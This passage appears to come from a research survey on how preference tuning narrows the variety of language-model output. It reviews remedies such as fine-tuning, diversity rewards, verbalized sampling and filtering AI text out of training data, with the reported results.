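Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can restore variety if a model learns from enough varied answers. Skobelev and colleagues tested this on survey questions by measuring how often two answers to the same question match. If 50% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C, two people picked at random give the same answer with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If a model always gives answer A, its answers match every time, which is 2.6 times as often as people's answers do.

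The researchers trained four tuned models on responses to three large surveys. Before this training, three of the four typically repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough training data, all four repeated answers about as often as people. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers, and training reduced their variety towards the human level.

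The researchers also proved a limit on how far a model's variety can differ from people's. If $C$ is the probability that two answers coincide, then

$$|C_{\text{human}}-C_{\text{model}}|\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{model})}.$$

A divergence of 0.01, for example, allows a gap of at most 0.1. The guarantee applies only when the model has learned the human distribution closely. A ratio near 1 is weaker evidence, since a model that chose C half the time and A only 20% of the time would also score 1 in the example above.

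Smaller sets of human examples have helped less. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on maths problems from a school curriculum and on teachers' comments on essays. They used roughly half of 1,477 problems and 3,021 comments, and tested the models on topics and assignments left out of training. The models' output was still 78% more repetitive in wording than the human texts and 30% more alike in meaning. A quarter of the essay comments failed a check for accuracy or relevance. These results are compatible with the survey result, because the models had less to learn from and had to apply it to new topics.

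Another approach is meant to keep the variety that a model had after pretraining. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) added short tags to the pretraining text describing features such as its topic, setting and characters. During SFT, the model learned to write answers that fit given tags, but it was barely trained to choose the tags itself. When it received a prompt, it first picked tags, much as it had learned to in pretraining, and then wrote an answer to match.

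The variety score for stories is based on features such as genre and location, which another model labeled. At 2.5 billion parameters, the base model scored 8.56, compared with 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the tags, which recovers about 85% of the loss. Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed. However, some of the sample stories are hardly coherent, such as one that describes soaring crime followed by an alarming decline in the medical field.

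The main drawback is that developers have to tag the pretraining text. When Springer and colleagues used tags only in SFT, most of the benefit disappeared. For existing models, *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that takes less work: restoring some of a tuned model's layers to their pretrained values. On questions with many correct answers, this made the answers more varied while keeping nearly all of them correct.

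### Rewarding different answers

Ordinary preference tuning scores each answer by itself, so a model isn't penalized for giving the same good answer every time. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) presents a method, DivPO, that trains the model to prefer rare, high-quality answers over common, low-quality ones.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) builds variety into the reward. Its method, MoDA, has a model write six answers to each prompt, each under an instruction such as "You are role 3". An answer earns a variety bonus only if a reward model scores it above a threshold, which is based on the original model's answers to the same prompt. The bonus for answer $i$ is its distance from the most similar of the other five:

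$$d_i=\min_{j\ne i}\frac{1-\cos(e_i,e_j)}{2},$$

where $e_i$ is the answer's embedding. Because only the nearest answer counts, one eccentric answer can't earn a bonus for five identical ones.

The original model, Qwen3 8B, produced 18 different shades of blue in 100 attempts, and MoDA produced 40. The table compares MoDA with DivPO and with DARLING, which multiplies a quality score by a variety score. Variety is the average embedding distance on four sets of creative and scientific prompts, and the last column is the average score on seven tests of general ability.

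| Training | Variety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3 8B) | 0.16 | 62.9% |
| DivPO | 0.27 | 66.2% |
| DARLING | 0.31 | 57.9% |
| MoDA | 0.42 | 73.2% |

More than four fifths of the gain in general ability comes from two tests on which Qwen3 8B did unusually badly, and the gain shrinks to one point when the models reason before answering. With reasoning, MoDA's variety was much higher still, but its quality score on one of the creative benchmarks fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

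The quality threshold is essential. A version rewarded only for variety gave the most varied answers, but its accuracy fell sharply when it answered under the numbered roles.

The method can also produce only narrow variety. When asked six times for a well-received book, Qwen3 8B always chose *To Kill a Mockingbird*. MoDA gave six different books, but four had similar titles (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*). People would see this variety only if a chatbot company assigned different roles to different users, because the model is designed to answer normally without a role.

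### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, needs no training. The user asks for several answers and the probability of each, for example:

> Write five short stories about a bear. Next to each, give the probability that you would write it. Pick the stories at random from everything you might write, not just the most likely ones.

Asking only for stories with a probability below 10% makes them more unusual.

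Asking for a range of responses with probabilities helps because a tuned model tends to give the most typical response to any request. A request for one joke typically gets a familiar joke, while a request for a range of jokes with probabilities gets a plausible range, which should be closer to what the model learned in pretraining. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for US states with probabilities, its average probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a public pretraining corpus. With ordinary prompts, models kept naming California and Texas.

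Jang and colleagues found a similar gap between what GPT-4o can describe and what it does. Told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 attempts. It could state the split correctly, but this was easy because the prompt contained the percentages. They also tested it on 100 questions from US opinion surveys, where it had to supply the percentages itself. GPT-4o's average error was 0.22 when it was asked to estimate the public's answers directly, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people.

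In creative writing, verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning as ordinary prompting did. On poems, the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 kept about 67% of its base model's variety after DPO, against 24% with ordinary prompts. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
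|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list brought nearly all of the gain in variety, but for stories it brought almost none. Asking for probabilities doesn't seem to help much on simple questions with many correct answers. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers per question. It covered 92.8% of the possible answers when the prompt just asked for all of them, and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, asking for probabilities raised coverage by about one point. Schaeffer and colleagues found that just rewording a prompt also raises measured variety.

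Small models handle the format poorly. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 target distributions. For 46 of them, the model's list gave every outcome a probability of zero, and for another 14 it contained only invalid outcomes. Zhang and colleagues found that lists also lowered the quality of creative writing, though less in larger models.

A more serious criticism is that much of the new variety can be superficial. Tan and colleagues tried verbalized sampling and a similar prompt on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and four open models. In maths, changes of names and numbers accounted for between a quarter and half of the increase in wording variety for GPT-5.2 and Gemini. With verbalized sampling, Gemini's maths problems were as varied as human ones by embedding distance. But across the models, 64% of problems still only asked students to calculate something,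 compared with 81% with ordinary prompts and 49% of human problems. Problems that ask students to find the flaw in someone's reasoning, or to match an equation to its graph, stayed as rare as before.

A model also starts each request afresh, so it can keep favouring the same choices across requests. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models write stories with blanks for the characters' names, then propose five sets of names with probabilities. On average, this reduced the chance of two characters sharing a name by 89%. Even so, one Qwen model named 9% to 12% of its characters "Elara" throughout a run of 209 stories.

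### Keeping model text out of training data

The simplest filter selects text by date, since people wrote almost all web text from before ChatGPT. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in simulations that keeping such text in every new corpus prevented a runaway decline in model quality. But a corpus limited to that text would lack four years of events and vocabulary, and it would again contain model-written prose if the developer had a model rephrase the old pages.

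Developers can also select training data by source, since Visokay and colleagues found AI text to be much rarer on .edu and .gov sites than on .com sites. But relying on .edu and .gov sites would exclude much everyday writing. Hugging Face's filter for educational pages had a similar drawback.

Filtering with a detector makes it possible to keep recent pages from any source, but detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text as AI. Suppose 240 of 1,000 pages contain AI text, and a filter has the error rates of Pangram's open version on English text. It would remove 174 of the AI pages (72.5%) and 34 of the 760 human pages (4.5%). Of the 792 pages left, 66 would contain AI text, so the AI share would fall from 24% to 8.3%.

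In the toy calculation of how a word spreads through successive corpora, this would make a word level off at about 0.5% of texts instead of 15.7% if tuning multiplies its odds by ten. A word would still keep spreading if tuning multiplies its odds by more than about 12.

The 34 human pages lost in every 1,000 aren't a random sample. The detector flags them because they resemble AI text, so the filter probably removes more tidy, formal writing than casual writing. It would also remove writing by people who have picked up the tuned style, which would make the corpus a less accurate record of current English. Pangram's commercial version makes almost no such mistakes on pages from before 2022, but its errors on recent pages are harder to check because nobody knows whether a person or an AI wrote them.

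Filters also miss some AI pages. In the study by Anand and colleagues, Pangram flagged less than a tenth of base-model text, which suggests that it mostly detects the tuned style rather than machine authorship itself. A filter like this lets through AI text that lacks the usual markers, even if its ideas are just as repetitive.

Labels would let developers identify model-written text without guessing. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark such text in a form that software can read. It also requires publishers to disclose AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest. But the marking rule exempts tools that only help with standard editing, and publishers don't have to disclose text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for. These exemptions cover much of the polishing and drafting through which the style of preference-tuned models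 spreads.

### Disclosure and lists of AI signs

Disclosing AI use tells readers how a text was written but doesn't change its wording or ideas. Disclosure is also rare when it is optional, as Russell and colleagues found in American newspapers.

Lists of AI signs affect writing, though not always as intended. Wikipedia's editors keep a public guide called "Signs of AI writing", which covers inflated claims of importance, stock phrases and too much bold type, among other habits. They warn that these are only signs, and that removing them can leave deeper faults in place. A writer or developer who wants to avoid detection can use the guide as a list of things to delete.

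People seem to remove mainly the signs of model writing they have heard of, such as em dashes and "delve", and leave the lesser-known ones. The models' style also changes, so a list of these signs from 2024 would now miss much of it.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested such a list on characters' names. They gave each of 20 models its own 20 most common names and told it not to use them. The chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 1.6%, but most of the remaining repetition came from new favourites. Gemma 3 often used "Hemlock", and Llama 3.3, which had rarely named its characters before, used "Zorvath" 78 times. Many of the replacements were invented, and the share of names in the English stories that appear in an official register of real names fell from 52% to 20%.

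Telling the models to avoid clichéd names didn't reduce repetition. The best method combined verbalized sampling with a running count of the names already used, so that a name became less likely the more often it appeared. This lowered the chance of a shared name to 0.4% and kept the names more realistic than the ban did, but it took 3.3 times as many tokens. The stories are harder to vary than the names. When the researchers stopped specifying what each story had to include, the stories became more alike, and the instruction about clichéd names made almost no difference.
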